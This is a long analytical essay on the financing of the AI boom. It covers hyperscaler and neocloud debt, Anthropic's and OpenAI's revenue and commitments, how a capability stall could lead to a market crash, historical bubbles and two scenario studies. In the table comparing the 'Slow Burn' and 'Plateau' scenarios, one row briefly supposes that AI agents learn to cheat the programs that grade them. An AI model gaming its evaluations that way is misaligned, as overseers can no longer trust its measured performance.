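Most of the money comes from hyperscalers, the technology companies that run the largest cloud-computing services. Dong, in *Banks retreat and bonds sell at a discount*, cites an estimate that Amazon, Google, Microsoft and their peers would spend about $700 billion on capital expenditure in 2026. They had issued nearly $160 billion of investment-grade bonds, which rating agencies consider fairly safe, and this would cover less than a quarter of the spending. Most of the rest has to come from profits on advertising, shopping and software, which wouldn't disappear if AI stopped improving. But the companies are relying more on debt. Mills (2026), in *Banks are pulling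 back as AI's massive debt pile disconnects*, cites a Goldman Sachs forecast that big technology companies will borrow more than a third of what they invest in AI in 2027.

Neoclouds such as CoreWeave, one of the largest, have less to fall back on. They buy AI chips largely on credit and rent them out. Some of their biggest customers are AI developers, whose ability to pay depends on fast growth.

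The Anthropic results in *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Nolan, 2026) come from a securities filing. OpenAI is privately held, so its figures mostly come from leaks. *OpenAI’s revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating after GPT-6.2’s disappointing debut* (Forlini, 2026) and *OpenAI’s Revenue Is Flattening Out Right When It Desperately Needs Growth* (Landymore, 2026) describe these leaks.

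| | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Latest revenue | $17 billion in the third quarter of 2026 | About $50 billion annualised, end of November |
| Recent growth | 47% in the third quarter, after 144% in the second | Roughly none in two months, after 50% in the third quarter |
| Operating loss, third quarter | $0.6 billion | $13.5 billion |
| Money available | $146.6 billion at the end of September, including a credit line | About $130 billion |

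Annualised revenue is what a company would earn in a year if sales continued at their recent rate. OpenAI's version also includes a projection of how much customers will use its products, so it is less certain than Anthropic's quarterly revenue. OpenAI's annualised revenue was about 20% below the company's internal expectations. OpenAI says that it is growing rapidly and that its annualised revenue from businesses doubled in the third quarter.

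OpenAI was also struggling to complete a $20 billion funding round, even after lowering the amount and its target valuation. It expected to burn $45 billion in cash in 2026. At that rate, $130 billion would last nearly three years, so a few bad months wouldn't bankrupt the company, but they could force it to order less computing power.

Investors were far more generous to Anthropic. Its listing on 19 November raised $81 billion, more than any previous listing, at a valuation of about $1.5 trillion. That was roughly 22 times its annualized third-quarter revenue. On 4 December the shares were trading 45% above the offer price.

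### Anthropic's $895 billion of commitments

Anthropic disclosed in its filing that it had committed to about $895 billion of future spending, mostly on computing and infrastructure. If revenue stayed at $17 billion a quarter, the company would take about 13 years to bring in that much. If revenue kept growing by 47% a quarter, cumulative revenue would pass that amount in the third quarter of 2028, eight quarters after the filing's figures end.

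| Revenue growth per quarter | Quarters until total revenue passes $895 billion | Revenue in that quarter |
|---|---|---|
| None | 53 (about 13 years) | $17 billion |
| 5% | 26 (6½ years) | $60 billion |
| 10% | 19 (under 5 years) | $104 billion |
| 20% | 13 (just over 3 years) | $182 billion |
| 47% | 8 (2 years) | $371 billion |

The last row is hard to believe, because revenue of $371 billion a quarter is nearly $1.5 trillion a year, more than 1% of world output. But the middle rows are more reassuring than the first. Growth of 10% a quarter would be a severe disappointment after 47%, yet it would still bring in the full sum in under five years.

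The example leaves out operating costs. Anthropic's came to $17.5 billion in the third quarter, slightly more than its revenue, so it had nothing left for the commitments. But some of those costs were for computing that the new contracts will partly replace, so subtracting all of them would count some computing twice. If half of all revenue could go towards the commitments, meeting them would take 26 years in the flat case and two and a half years in the fastest case.

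The schedule of payments matters at least as much. Spread evenly over ten years, $895 billion is about $22 billion a quarter, which is more than Anthropic's current revenue. Over 20 years, it would be about $11 billion a quarter. Even a company with excellent long-term prospects can go bankrupt if too many bills come due early. Anthropic's cash and the proceeds of the listing together cover only about 25% of the commitments.

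EconoTimes' *Anthropic Discloses $895.4 Billion in Commitments, $16.96 Billion Q3 Revenue* (2026) reports that the stated total excludes another $150 billion to $175 billion in estimated payments for computing. Including them lengthens the flat case to more than 15 years but leaves the fastest case at eight quarters. The extra payments would barely affect a rapidly growing company but might force one that has stopped growing to renegotiate.

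### Would customers stop paying more?

OpenAI's experience with GPT-6.2 is the closest thing to a test. Revenue was flat, which people inside the company attributed to customers not spending more. The model's poor reception was at least part of the reason. One early tester "genuinely hated" parts of it and preferred Anthropic's Opus 5.5 for coding.

But GPT-6.2 did not mark a stall in capability. It reached 100% on ARC-AGI-3 with an adapted setup and impressed the same tester with its ability to operate a computer. Customers also had alternatives. Forlini reports that Google's new Neon model was gaining market share and that Amazon's open model, Ergo, had made a good start. OpenAI's flat revenue shows that a company can suffer when its customers prefer a rival's product. In a general stall, no rival would offer anything much better, so total spending might hold up even if individual companies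 lost customers.

Many businesses have also barely begun to use existing AI. Ioannis Antonoglou, a co-founder of the AI company Reflection AI, thinks they may need "a decade or two decades" to redesign their operations around it. If that is right, sales of a 2026 model could keep rising for years after models stop improving. Sevilla's finding that demand for models' output was growing much faster than capacity supports this in the short run. Slow adoption is a problem for lenders, however, because a chip bought in 2026 may be nearly worthless by the time a cautious insurance company has rebuilt its claims department around AI.

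This is the weakest step in the argument. Nobody has yet seen how customers respond when all frontier models stop improving, and the evidence on adoption suggests that many would keep buying more.

### Falling prices

The case that prices would fall is much stronger. Amodei describes the leading American developers as rarely more than a few months apart. If the leader stopped improving while the others kept going, it could lose its advantage within a year. Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, would catch up later. Customers who could get the same work from several suppliers would have no reason to pay any of them much more than the cost of the computing.

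A price cut can reduce profits by a much larger percentage than it reduces the price. Suppose a developer charges $10 for work that costs it $4 in computing. If a rival catches up and the price falls to $5, the profit on each sale drops from $6 to $1, before research spending. The developer would then have to sell six times as much to earn what it did before.

Prices were already falling without a stall. Anthropic estimated that price cuts on new model versions and contractual discounts took about $600 million off its revenue between the second and third quarters. Total revenue still rose by $5.4 billion, so growth in usage added about ten times as much revenue as the lower prices removed. But some of that usage came from new and better models. In a stall, price cuts would continue or deepen, while better models would no longer bring in new usage.

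The IMF's *World Economic Outlook* (April 2026) warns that, even without a stall, intense competition could reduce AI companies' markups, leading to less investment and an abrupt fall in markets. This could happen even if AI made the economy more productive as hoped, with the gains going to customers.

### From a lower forecast to a lower share price

Share prices depend mostly on profits that companies haven't made yet, so a slowdown in growth is enough to lower them. A company with $68 billion of annual revenue, four times Anthropic's third-quarter figure, would reach $516 billion after five years of 50% annual growth, but only $169 billion at 20%. Its revenue would still have more than doubled, but an investor who expected 50% growth would have to cut the forecast by two-thirds. The investor would probably also pay less for each dollar of profit, because the company's future growth would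 be slower.

Investors have reacted to revenue news within hours. Wheatley (2026), in *AI stocks crumble on report that OpenAI's annualized revenue is much lower*, describes a fall in AI stocks in October after OpenAI's sales were reported to be lower than investors had believed. On 4 December, after the report that OpenAI's revenue had stopped growing, CoreWeave's shares fell by 12% and Nvidia's by 8%, although Nvidia had other problems that week. Anthropic's shares barely moved. Shareholders apparently read the news as a problem for OpenAI and its suppliers rather than a sign that demand for AI had run out.

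### Lenders have already become cautious

Mills reports that companies worldwide issued $23 billion of AI-related debt in September 2026, down from $113 billion in June. JPMorgan's chief executive, Jamie Dimon, confirmed that the bank was tightening credit. Bankers came to consider about $18 billion of loans for an Oracle data-centre campus stressed, and the neocloud Firmus shelved plans to list its shares. CoreWeave's bonds fell so far that their yield, the annual return to someone buying at the lower price, rose above 15%. Slashdot's *CoreWeave's Debt Stress Tests Private Credit's AI Financing Boom* (2026), which quotes a Reuters report, describes the bonds as distressed, meaning that investors saw a serious risk of not being repaid.

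A yield like that can stop a project even if investors still believe in the technology. Suppose a data centre costs $10 billion, earns $1.2 billion a year after running costs, and borrows $8 billion. At 8% interest, it pays lenders $640 million a year and keeps $560 million. At 15%, it pays them the whole $1.2 billion. Dong describes real projects close to this point, with borrowing costs not far below a required return of 12%.

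Lenders have become choosier even about projects with strong customers. CleanSpark, a bitcoin-mining company that was building a data centre for Meta, sold $2.3 billion of bonds at 98.5 cents on the dollar and still had to offer 7.875% interest. All four high-yield bond sales for data centres since July involved a discount, compared with three of the ten before that. Société Générale, Sumitomo Mitsui and Mitsubishi UFJ, which all helped finance flagship AI projects, have become more careful about new loans.

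Still, by the time of Dong's article no large deal had collapsed for lack of buyers, and a fixed-income manager quoted there said the change was that investors were getting better terms. JRJ's *AI debt financing surges* (2026) reports that at the end of October the cost of insuring the debt of Broadcom, SpaceX and Oracle against default had risen to levels more usual for risky borrowers. The technology giants still raised tens of billions of dollars that week. The trading firm Citadel Securities, whose warning the article describes, was concerned that the industry would need trillions more over the next few years, but it was not predicting an imminent credit crunch.

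This link has the best evidence of any, but lenders became cautious because of the amount of debt, rising interest rates and construction delays, not because of any stall in capability.

### Suppliers that fund their own customers

Circular deals make the withdrawal of money more dangerous. Suppose a chipmaker invests $10 billion in a developer, which spends it on the chipmaker's products. If half of the chipmaker's $10 billion in sales is profit, and investors value the company at 20 times its profits, the order adds $100 billion to its market value. If the developer then runs out of money, the chipmaker loses both its investment and the next order, and its shareholders could lose ten times the amount it invested.

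Vamvakidis and Wu (2026), in *Global Financial Markets Face Rising Risks From AI, Bond Yields, and Cyberattacks*, report that the IMF, which monitors the world's financial system, examined 14 such arrangements made since 2023. The deals involved about $300 billion in equity and $650 billion in debt, in exchange for $1.4 trillion in promised future revenue. The financing equals about two-thirds of the promised revenue. Trouble at a few important recipients would simultaneously lower revenue forecasts across the group, reduce the value of the investments, and weaken the debt behind the deals.

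These deals can be legitimate. Carmakers have long lent customers the money to buy cars, which works as long as the customers have incomes. AI developers do have incomes, and Anthropic's quarterly revenue rose twelvefold in a year, mostly from people and businesses paying to use its models. But a supplier's sales and its customers' solvency now depend on the same forecast. If that forecast is too optimistic, the supplier could lose both sales and the money it put into its customers.

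They also depend on the supplier's willingness to continue, which has become less certain. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, resigned abruptly in November after press reports about his private life, according to *Colette Kress named Nvidia interim CEO* (Revell, 2026). *Game over, man* (Marcus, 2026) quotes a Wall Street Journal report that Kress, the interim chief executive, was expected to rein in the company's financing of computing deals and start-ups. A neocloud that relied on Nvidia's support could fail if Nvidia withdrew it, even if customers wanted every chip the neocloud had.

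### Cancelled orders

The final link has the least direct evidence so far. SemiAnalysis's lower forecast for spending on AI chips, which the firm blamed partly on tighter financing, roughly fits the chain. Yet spending rises every year in that forecast, and the firm found April's stories of mass cancellations badly exaggerated. Abandoning a half-finished building is expensive, unlike cutting a plan that existed only in a forecast.

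Contracts also limit who can back out. When the power supply for Oracle's New Mexico campus ran late, Oracle sent the campus's developer a force majeure notice, a claim that events beyond its control excused or postponed its obligations. According to Dong, people familiar with the loan thought Oracle would owe its rent even if the electricity never arrived. Such terms protect lenders and keep construction going for a while after optimism fades. They also shift losses to the tenant, and if the tenant is an AI developer with hundreds of billions of dollars of commitments and no growth, it may be unable to pay the lender in full, however strict the contract.

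A wave of cancellations would probably start with projects that had no building, tenant or financing yet. Hyperscalers could continue with their own sites, while weaker companies sold theirs at a discount or handed them to lenders.

### What a crash would cost

| Estimate | What happens in the scenario | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| IMF, October 2025 | AI shares fall moderately and credit tightens | Global growth lower by 0.4% relative to the baseline |
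| OECD, December 2026 | Energy prices stay high, shares fall further and investors demand more for taking risks | Global growth 0.7 percentage points lower in 2027 and 0.6 in 2028 |
| Ana Galvao, Bloomberg, December 2026 | US shares fall 20%, credit becomes dearer and data-centre investment pauses | Global output 1.3% lower in the first year, about $1.6 trillion |

The IMF repeated its estimate in January in *Global economy shakes off tariff shock amid tech driven boom* (2026), adding that losses could be larger if technology investment fell more sharply, with the United States and Asia worst affected. *OECD flags two major threats to the world's economy* (The News International, 2026) gives the OECD's figures for both years. Feng (2026) interviewed Galvao for *What AI risks does the global economy face?*, which reports the OECD's reasoning in more detail.

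The three scenarios describe different events. The OECD's includes expensive energy, so an AI crash alone would account for only part of its loss. In that scenario, the world economy still grows by about 2.6% in 2027, compared with the 3.3% the OECD expects. Galvao's scenario is closest to the house of cards, because investment in data centres stops for a time. US growth nearly stops too, and Galvao warned that the damage could be greater if banks stopped working normally.

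A rough check suggests Galvao's figure is reasonable. The hyperscalers' $700 billion is a little under 0.6% of world output. Losing a full year of that spending would directly account for nearly half of the 1.3%, and the rest would have to come from shareholders' losses, more expensive credit and lower confidence.

Those effects would spread in several ways. Shareholders would feel poorer and spend less. Investors who had borrowed to buy AI shares would have to sell other assets to repay their loans, which would push down prices elsewhere. Asian factories that make chips and servers would lose orders. The OECD also points to collateral, the property a lender can seize if a borrower fails to pay. Data-centre companies borrow against their chips, which new hardware can make obsolete before they have earned back their cost. As the chips lose value, the companies can borrow less, just when they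 most need to refinance.

The OECD's account completes the feedback loop in the house-of-cards scenario. Disappointing earnings make finance more expensive, so companies delay or abandon data centres, and developers later have less computing power to improve their models.

### Gary Marcus, Ed Zitron and the replies

Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and longtime critic of language models, has warned since 2023 that generative AI could fail financially. In *The great Generative AI unraveling*, Marcus (2026) argues that developers use similar methods on similar data, so none of them can keep a technical lead. He says this leads to price wars while training gets more expensive. The Claude 5.5 models alone reportedly cost $10 billion to develop. Marcus also thinks models remain too unreliable to earn customers a return, and that far too many companies depend on Nvidia's money.

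Much of this has held up. OpenAI lost its lead, prices fell, and Nvidia's financing of the industry became a weakness as soon as Nvidia's leadership changed. But Marcus has been much less reliable on timing, and admits that high valuations lasted far longer than expected. On 16 November Marcus wrote that the bubble seemed to have popped and doubted that Anthropic could easily sell its shares in such a market. Three days later, the company completed the largest listing ever. Marcus had guessed that Anthropic would be lucky to be valued at $1.5 trillion. That was about right at the offer price, but by early December the shares implied a valuation of nearly $2.2 trillion.

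Ed Zitron, who writes a newsletter on the technology industry, puts more weight on the cost of each sale. He argues that AI companies charge less than their services cost to run, so growth makes their losses bigger, and that prices high enough to cover those costs would drive customers away. OpenAI's loss of $13.5 billion in a quarter fits this description fairly well, but Anthropic's results don't. Anthropic's third-quarter loss included about $2 billion of non-cash charges for matching employees' donations, and without them it would have made an operating profit of about $1.4 billion. Mills adds that more cash came in than went out. These results refute the claim that nobody can sell this technology for more than it costs, though one company's success doesn't rescue the industry.

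The technology analyst Benedict Evans regards the spending as large but affordable. This is convincing for the hyperscalers, which could write off a year of data centres and survive because people would still search, shop and store files. It is much less convincing for neoclouds. Gartner, a research firm that Mills cites, predicts that more than 80% of them will stop operating independently by 2030.

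Gartner also expects AI providers to spend $7 trillion on infrastructure through 2030 and to earn no more than $3.6 trillion of related revenue in that time. The gap is alarming, but it partly reflects timing. A data centre that opens in 2029 will earn most of its revenue after 2030, so the comparison includes its full cost but only a year or two of its sales. But revenue also has to cover electricity and staff, and chips wear out or become obsolete within years. Investors may not lose their money, but they will need rapid growth in the 2030s to get it back.

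### A crash without a stall

The crash of November 2026 showed that the market can fall without a stall in AI capability. It wiped out some $3 trillion while METR's time horizons were rising faster than ever. Commentators blamed Nvidia's change of leadership, election results that made tighter rules more likely, and doubts about debt. The damage was narrow at first. EconoTimes' *NVIDIA Shares Slide 12.75% During CEO Transition as Indexes Rise* (2026) reports that Nvidia fell sharply in the five trading days to 13 November while the main American share indexes rose.

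Higher interest rates could do the same on a larger scale. Vamvakidis and Wu warn that higher yields on government bonds reduce the value of other assets, including AI companies. A profit of $100 that arrives in ten years is worth $61 today to an investor who requires 5% a year, and $46 to one who requires 8%. The higher rate reduces the value by about a quarter, even if nothing about the technology has changed. Companies whose profits are furthest in the future lose the most.

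### A stall without a crash

A stall could pass without a crash only if revenue kept growing from wider use of the same models. Airliners stopped getting faster around 1960, and airlines went on to carry many times more passengers, though competition kept their profits thin. AI developers could have a similar future. A stall would even save them money at first, since a company that expects no gain from its next $10 billion model can skip training it. But its rivals could do the same, and once they all sold much the same product, customers would probably get most of the savings through lower prices.

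The damage would also depend on how quickly progress slowed. In a gradual slowdown, investors would lower their forecasts a little at a time, while companies finished the buildings they had started and signed fewer new contracts. If Cahn is right that only human-level AI can justify the spending, even a gradual slowdown would end badly. But the commitments in Anthropic's filing can be met without human-level AI, as long as revenue grows several times over within a few years. How soon it must grow depends on when the payments are due. A stall in 2027, before most businesses had adopted AI and while the largest payments were still to come, would be much more dangerous than the same stall in 2032.

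## What would survive a stall or a crash

A crash in AI shares would cost investors money whatever happened to the technology. In the house-of-cards scenario, the crash would also slow AI progress because companies would have less money to buy chips, and the slower progress would drive away more investors. How far this loop would run depends on how strongly each step affects the next.

### From lost money to lost progress

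By the earlier estimates, compute growth accounts for about 56% of progress if better algorithms don't need more compute, and for all of it if algorithmic progress slows in proportion when compute growth slows. Suppose a setback cuts the pace of progress by 20% and investors respond by slowing the growth of compute. That slows progress again, and the cycle repeats.

| Investors' response to each 10% loss of pace | Total loss of pace if algorithms don't need more compute | Total loss if they do |
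|---|---|---|
| Compute growth falls by 5% | 28% | 40% |
| Compute growth falls by 10% | 46% | Keeps getting worse |
| Compute growth falls by 15% | Keeps getting worse | Keeps getting worse |

Even where the loss keeps growing, it has a limit as long as companies keep buying chips. If spending on new chips halved and then stayed flat, total compute would still grow by nearly half each year. But nobody has measured how strongly investors respond to slower progress, and in a panic their response might be far out of proportion to the slowdown.

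The damage from a crash would also depend on its cause. If models had stopped improving because extra compute no longer helped, losing compute would have little effect on capability, though developers would still lose the researchers and experiments they would need to find a new method. The loop would do the most damage if investors pulled out while bigger training runs were still producing better models. It would therefore be weaker in the usual house-of-cards scenario, where a technical stall comes first, than after a purely financial crash.

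### Todd on a crash in AI shares

Benjamin Todd's *AI stocks could crash* (2024) noted that option prices implied about a 15% chance of Nvidia's shares losing more than half their value within a year. Todd thought a sell-off could start if AI revenue merely failed to double in a year, even if capability kept rising. A 50% fall in AI shares might push back his estimated date for transformative AI (AI that changes society on the scale of the industrial revolution) by a couple of years.

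A reader argued that a crash could do more harm than that, because AI depends unusually heavily on investment. Apple held over $250 billion in cash in 2017 and had no good way to invest it, so a loss of funding would hardly have slowed the iPhone. But AI progress relies on spending that grows exponentially.

Todd agreed that a large and lasting fall in compute investment would slow AI a lot, but said past investment has already "baked in" much of the growth in compute, so cuts might take a couple of years to have an effect. By then, further advances might have attracted new money. This persuaded the reader, who now thinks the feedback loop is less likely to slow AI significantly. Todd also pointed out that share prices can crash without investment falling much, though he found this less plausible than in 2024 because debt now pays for more of the compute.

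The delay is shorter for chips than for buildings. The second half of Todd's reply depends on why investors left. If a financial scare drove them away, two more years of growing compute would probably produce better models and bring some investors back. But the same compute might produce nothing that would change their minds if they left because of a technical stall.

### Governments and second-hand chips

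Governments could replace some of the lost money. Chatham House's *How an AI bubble bursting could erode US tech dominance* (2025) suggests that AI companies might turn to defence contracts, and notes that the Pentagon awarded them to four American developers in the summer of 2025. Together these were worth up to $800 million ($200 million each), less than 2% of what OpenAI expected to spend on compute in 2026. Defence work on that scale could keep a research team together but couldn't pay for a frontier data centre.

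A direct rescue would be larger but is politically difficult. *The AI Investment Cycle* (Goswami, 2026) recounts how OpenAI's finance chief, Sarah Friar, said in November 2025 that she would like the US government to provide a "backstop" for data-centre financing. President Trump's AI adviser, David Sacks, answered that there would be "no federal bailout for AI", and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the company didn't want guarantees. Both positions would be harder to maintain during a crash, especially if China keeps building. Lizzi Lee of the Asia Society Policy Institute considers China less exposed to a crash because its investment concentrates on using AI in factories, logistics and public services (*When it all comes crashing down*, Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists).

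Failed companies would also leave chips behind. Transformer's *What happens when the AI bubble bursts?* suggests that firms rich enough to survive could buy compute at "cents on the dollar" and perhaps speed up their own research. At the recent rate of improvement, a chip that cost $30,000 three years ago does as much work as $9,000 worth of new chips. Anyone who bought it for $3,000 would get that computing power for a third of the price of new chips, although the older chip would use more electricity.

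Buying chips from bankrupt rivals would help surviving developers much more than the frontier as a whole, because selling a chip doesn't increase the world's computing power. If a developer with 20% of the world's AI compute bought another 10% this way, its compute would grow by half, which equals about three months of growth at the fivefold annual rate. This gain would be useful but would happen only once. Mihir Kshirsagar of Princeton University, cited in the Bulletin, argues that newcomers would gain little because established companies could still afford the latest chips.

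### More work from the same model

If the best model of December 2026 were still the best in 2029, people would get much more out of it by then. The price of using it would fall, companies would build better software around it, and users could run more copies of it for longer. Gusev and Bernal Neira (2026), in *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers*, use these points to argue that most of their conclusions about science would hold even if capability stopped improving immediately.

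By some estimates, the cost of a given level of capability has fallen by a factor of five to ten every year. The table below shows what a job that costs $1,000 today would cost if that trend continued. The last column assumes that only chips improve, at the recent rate of 49% a year.

| | Price falls tenfold a year | Price falls fivefold a year | Only chips improve |
|---|---|---|---|
| Now | $1,000 | $1,000 | $1,000 |
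| After 1 year | $100 | $200 | $671 |
| After 2 years | $10 | $40 | $450 |
| After 3 years | $1 | $8 | $302 |

Prices during a stall would probably lie between those in the last two columns. Prices have fallen partly because researchers learned to get the same performance from smaller models, and that research overlaps with the work that advances the frontier. If researchers ran out of ideas, prices would fall more slowly.

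Better software around a model can also change what it achieves. In one experiment that Gusev and Bernal Neira describe, an agent running on Claude Opus 4.8 worked on open research problems for six days, and experts rejected both of its papers. Google's research system ScientistTwo uses the same model to write code and run experiments, yet human reviewers rated its papers about as highly as ones that conferences had accepted. The tasks were different, and ScientistTwo's came with programs that scored the results, so this isn't a controlled comparison. Still, it suggests that better software could improve on a frozen model's poor early results.

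Gusev and Bernal Neira tested how much work current models can do when they keep running. They gave groups of publicly available agents a research field, some papers and computing tools, and told them to make progress and not stop, but supplied no scientific ideas. Within weeks, using subscriptions that cost $800 a month, the agents had produced material for 45 potential papers in optimisation and physical science, including 22 complete drafts. The researchers found no major scientific error in the part they checked, and a computer has verified some of the proofs.

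At the other end of the scale, OpenAI ran about 10,000 agents for 88 hours to prove that the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe the flow of fluids, can break down when a smooth outside force drives the fluid. At list prices, a customer would have paid between several million and about ten million dollars for that run. Gusev and Bernal Neira place both projects on one curve linking computation to results. But OpenAI used a stronger internal model, so computation doesn't explain the whole difference in results. The single-model studies they cite are better evidence, and show that more computation reliably solves harder problems.

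Checking AI agents' work would become the main limit. In one run, AI agents wrote more notes in a day than the researchers could read in a week, and a full review would take months. Cheaper computing would add to that backlog unless people also found faster ways to check the work. Mathematics has an advantage because a computer can check every step of a formal proof, though someone still has to confirm that it proves the intended statement.

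### Patel's case for a smaller effect

Dwarkesh Patel, who interviews AI researchers, expected much less from models that had stopped improving. In an essay for the Dwarkesh Podcast (2025), he guessed that if progress stopped in June 2025, less than 25% of white-collar jobs would disappear. A researcher at Anthropic had told him that even after a total stall, companies could collect data on office tasks and automate them within five years.

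Patel had spent over a hundred hours trying to get models to tidy transcripts, choose clips and help write essays, and he rated the models five out of ten. His human editors were imperfect at first too, but they noticed what worked and got better. A model lost most of what it had learned when the session ended. He compared this to trying to teach the saxophone by giving each student one attempt and then handing the next student written notes on the mistakes, which wouldn't teach anyone to play, however good the notes were.

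The AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt replied that most useful tasks had a different obstacle. At the time, models couldn't match a software engineer given three hours, mainly because they got confused or handled long tasks badly. He thought some extra training would fix Patel's podcast problems, but nobody had yet turned that training into an easy-to-use product.

That obstacle is now far smaller. By November 2026, frontier models had a time horizon of about 40 hours on METR's tasks. In the research swarms, new agents have also used written notes to continue old agents' projects for weeks, which is roughly the saxophone method that Patel thought hopeless. But he had already allowed that notes work better in software, where nearly everything is text, and optimisation theory is similar. The swarms provide little evidence that notes can convey an editor's feel for an audience or a manager's knowledge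 of a difficult client. Frozen 2026 models would change the economy much more than frozen 2025 models, but Patel's argument still applies to jobs that depend on such unwritten knowledge.

His limit would also allow a very large business. Suppose frozen models took over work equal to 10 million office jobs costing $80,000 a year each, far less than a quarter of U.S. office jobs. If AI companies collected a quarter of the savings, they would earn $200 billion a year, about three times Anthropic's annualized third-quarter revenue.

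### AI winters, fibre and railways

AI has lost its funding twice before, in periods that researchers call AI winters. The first began when programs that solved small puzzles failed on realistic problems, where the number of possibilities was vastly larger. In 1973 the mathematician James Lighthill gave the British government a damning report on the field, and Britain withdrew most of its support. The US defence research agency, DARPA, cancelled a speech-recognition programme worth about $3 million a year. Britain resumed large-scale funding in 1983 through the Alvey programme, which put £350 million into computing research, including AI.

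In the 1980s, companies sold expert systems, which applied rules written by specialists, and special computers to run AI software. The market for these computers, worth about half a billion dollars, collapsed first, starting in 1987, as ordinary workstations caught up. Expert systems also proved expensive to keep up to date, and DARPA cut its funding again. Research on neural networks survived on small budgets, but boom-level investment returned only after 2012, some 25 years after the collapse.

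The internet boom of the late 1990s failed for lack of demand, although the technology worked. Telecom companies believed that internet traffic was growing tenfold a year when it was doubling. Over three years, that is the difference between a thousandfold increase and an eightfold one. According to the Dallas Fed, companies laid $90 billion worth of fibre-optic cable between 1997 and 2001, and by April 2001 less than 3% of the long-distance network was in use. New equipment that sent more data through each fibre made the glut worse. Shares in equipment makers fell by 86%, and, according to Goswami, the technology-heavy Nasdaq index fell by 78%.

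The fibre stayed in the ground and became very cheap to use. Deseret News' *Economy's slump idles 95% of fiber-optic lines* reported that the price of one ten-year line contract had dropped from $12 million in 1999 to $1.8 million. The Communications of the ACM's *Dark Fiber Is Lighting Up* reports that more than 60 telecom companies went bankrupt and that installation of new fibre didn't return to its 2000 level until about 2011. The Nasdaq took until 2015 to regain its peak, but internet use grew throughout.

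Britain's railway investment peaked at 7% of GDP during the boom of the 1840s, according to FocusEconomics' *Railway Mania*, while the $700 billion that the largest cloud companies were expected to spend in 2026 is a little over 2% of US output. Odlyzko (2012), in *The Railway Mania*, shows that the railways ran well but failed financially. Promoters promised lines that would cost about £20,000 a mile and bring in £2,000 a mile each year, a tenth of their cost. The new lines cost 50% to 100% more and mostly brought in £1,000 to £1,500 a mile, so yearly revenue before running expenses was only 2.5% to 5% of the cost of building them.

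Railway shares lost 64% of their value between the summer of 1845 and the end of 1849. Over the same period, the length of railway in service more than doubled, from about 2,500 miles to 6,000. This is the best historical support for Todd's point about delay, because companies kept building what they had started long after share prices began to fall. Investors also came back. Odlyzko describes another railway mania in the 1860s with about as much real investment.

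| Collapse | What failed first | What remained | Time to recover |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI, 1970s | Technology | Research ideas and a few laboratories | About 10 years in Britain |
| AI, late 1980s | Demand for special computers | Methods, and rule-based software in ordinary use | About 25 years to the next boom |
| Internet and fibre, 2000 | Demand, far below forecasts | 39 million miles of fibre | About 11 years for fibre, 15 for the Nasdaq |
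| British railways, 1845 | Finance | A network three times as long by 1851 | 15 to 20 years to the next boom |

A technical stall in AI would start for the same reason as the AI winter of the 1970s, and might also last until someone found a new method. But AI had hardly any customers in the 1970s, whereas Anthropic alone now takes in $17 billion a quarter. That revenue could keep a fair amount of research going through a long wait.

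Goswami expects AI infrastructure to outlast the companies that paid for it, as fibre and railways did. But Shane Greenstein, an economist at Harvard Business School, told Transformer that AI data centres might have a useful life of only three to five years and are poorly suited to other work. Their buildings and power connections will last much longer, but chips and servers make up most of the cost. If the next boom took ten years to arrive, the electricity supply would still be useful, but the chips would be nearly worthless.

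In the meantime the chips could run existing models. Greenstein objected that many of the sites are too far from users, but for most uses nobody would notice the distance. A reader of the article pointed out that a signal takes about 51 milliseconds to travel from San Francisco to New Orleans and back, while ChatGPT took roughly 530 milliseconds to start answering.

### "Slow Burn" and "Plateau"

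Two organisations have written detailed accounts of a disappointing future for AI. The UK Government Office for Science's *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026) includes "Slow Burn", one of five scenarios for testing government policy. *Advanced AI* (Özcan, Juijn and colleagues, 2025), written for the Centre for Future Generations, a European think tank, includes "Plateau". Neither organisation gives a probability for its scenario.

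| | "Slow Burn" | "Plateau" |
|---|---|---|
| Published | June 2026 | July 2025 |
| What happens to capability | Progress slows after 2028 | It hits a hard ceiling, with little progress by late 2026 |
| Technical causes | Too little compute, limits of current designs, scarce data for specialised work | High-quality text runs out, and agents learn to cheat the programs that grade them |
| What happens to money | A market correction in 2028 | Funding for large training sites dries up from 2026 |
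| Adoption | Wide, but with little autonomy for AI | Gradual, with smaller models running on phones and laptops |
| Recovery | Mostly complete by 2030 | Investors cautiously return during 2028, in one of two endings |

In "Slow Burn", the scenario at the bottom of the office's scale, AI progress slows but does not stop. Its systems are substantially more capable than those of 2026 and write nearly all code, but people are still better at open-ended work, negotiation and setting goals. Many start-ups collapse in 2028, while the largest technology companies cope. British growth suffers, but there is no recession. Frontier developers then put more effort into products than into better models. Money and capability affect each other in this scenario, but the feedback soon weakens.

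"Plateau" has a much stronger version of the loop. Shortages of data and investment together prevent companies from training larger models. In early 2027 a fictional company, FrontierAI, makes a last attempt with five times the compute of any earlier public model. In one ending, "A Bright Winter", the new model is only slightly better, AI shares plunge, and start-ups fold. People keep using coding assistants, research tools and AI companions, and open models keep prices low. In the other ending, "Decentralised Mayhem", the attempt succeeds, so the plateau ends after less than a year.

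The start of "Plateau" has already turned out wrong. In the scenario, the largest public models use well over 10^27 operations by mid-2026 but make little progress. The largest training run known to Epoch AI in July 2026 used about 5 × 10^26, yet time horizons were growing faster than ever. Developers may have kept larger runs secret, but the scenario clearly underestimated what they could get from their compute. Progress could still level off later, and the description of life after a crash doesn't depend on the date.

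Both scenarios are optimistic in assuming that markets revive within one to two years, since recovery took ten or more in the historical cases. A fast recovery is plausible if the largest technology companies keep investing from their own profits, because they don't have to wait for lenders. It is harder to believe if the cause is a technical ceiling. The Government Office for Science itself says that transformative capabilities might then require entirely new designs, and nobody can predict when those would arrive.

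### More time, less money for safety

A stall would give safety researchers time to study the most capable models before newer ones replace them. Governments could also write rules that are still current when they take effect. But some of the funding for AI safety would disappear with the boom. Todd warned that many donors to AI safety hold AI shares, and that people who had urged caution could look like alarmists who fell for a bubble. In the scenario "Slow Burn", cutbacks also restrict safety research. Its outlook to 2040 adds that a sudden breakthrough after a quiet decade could catch institutions unprepared.

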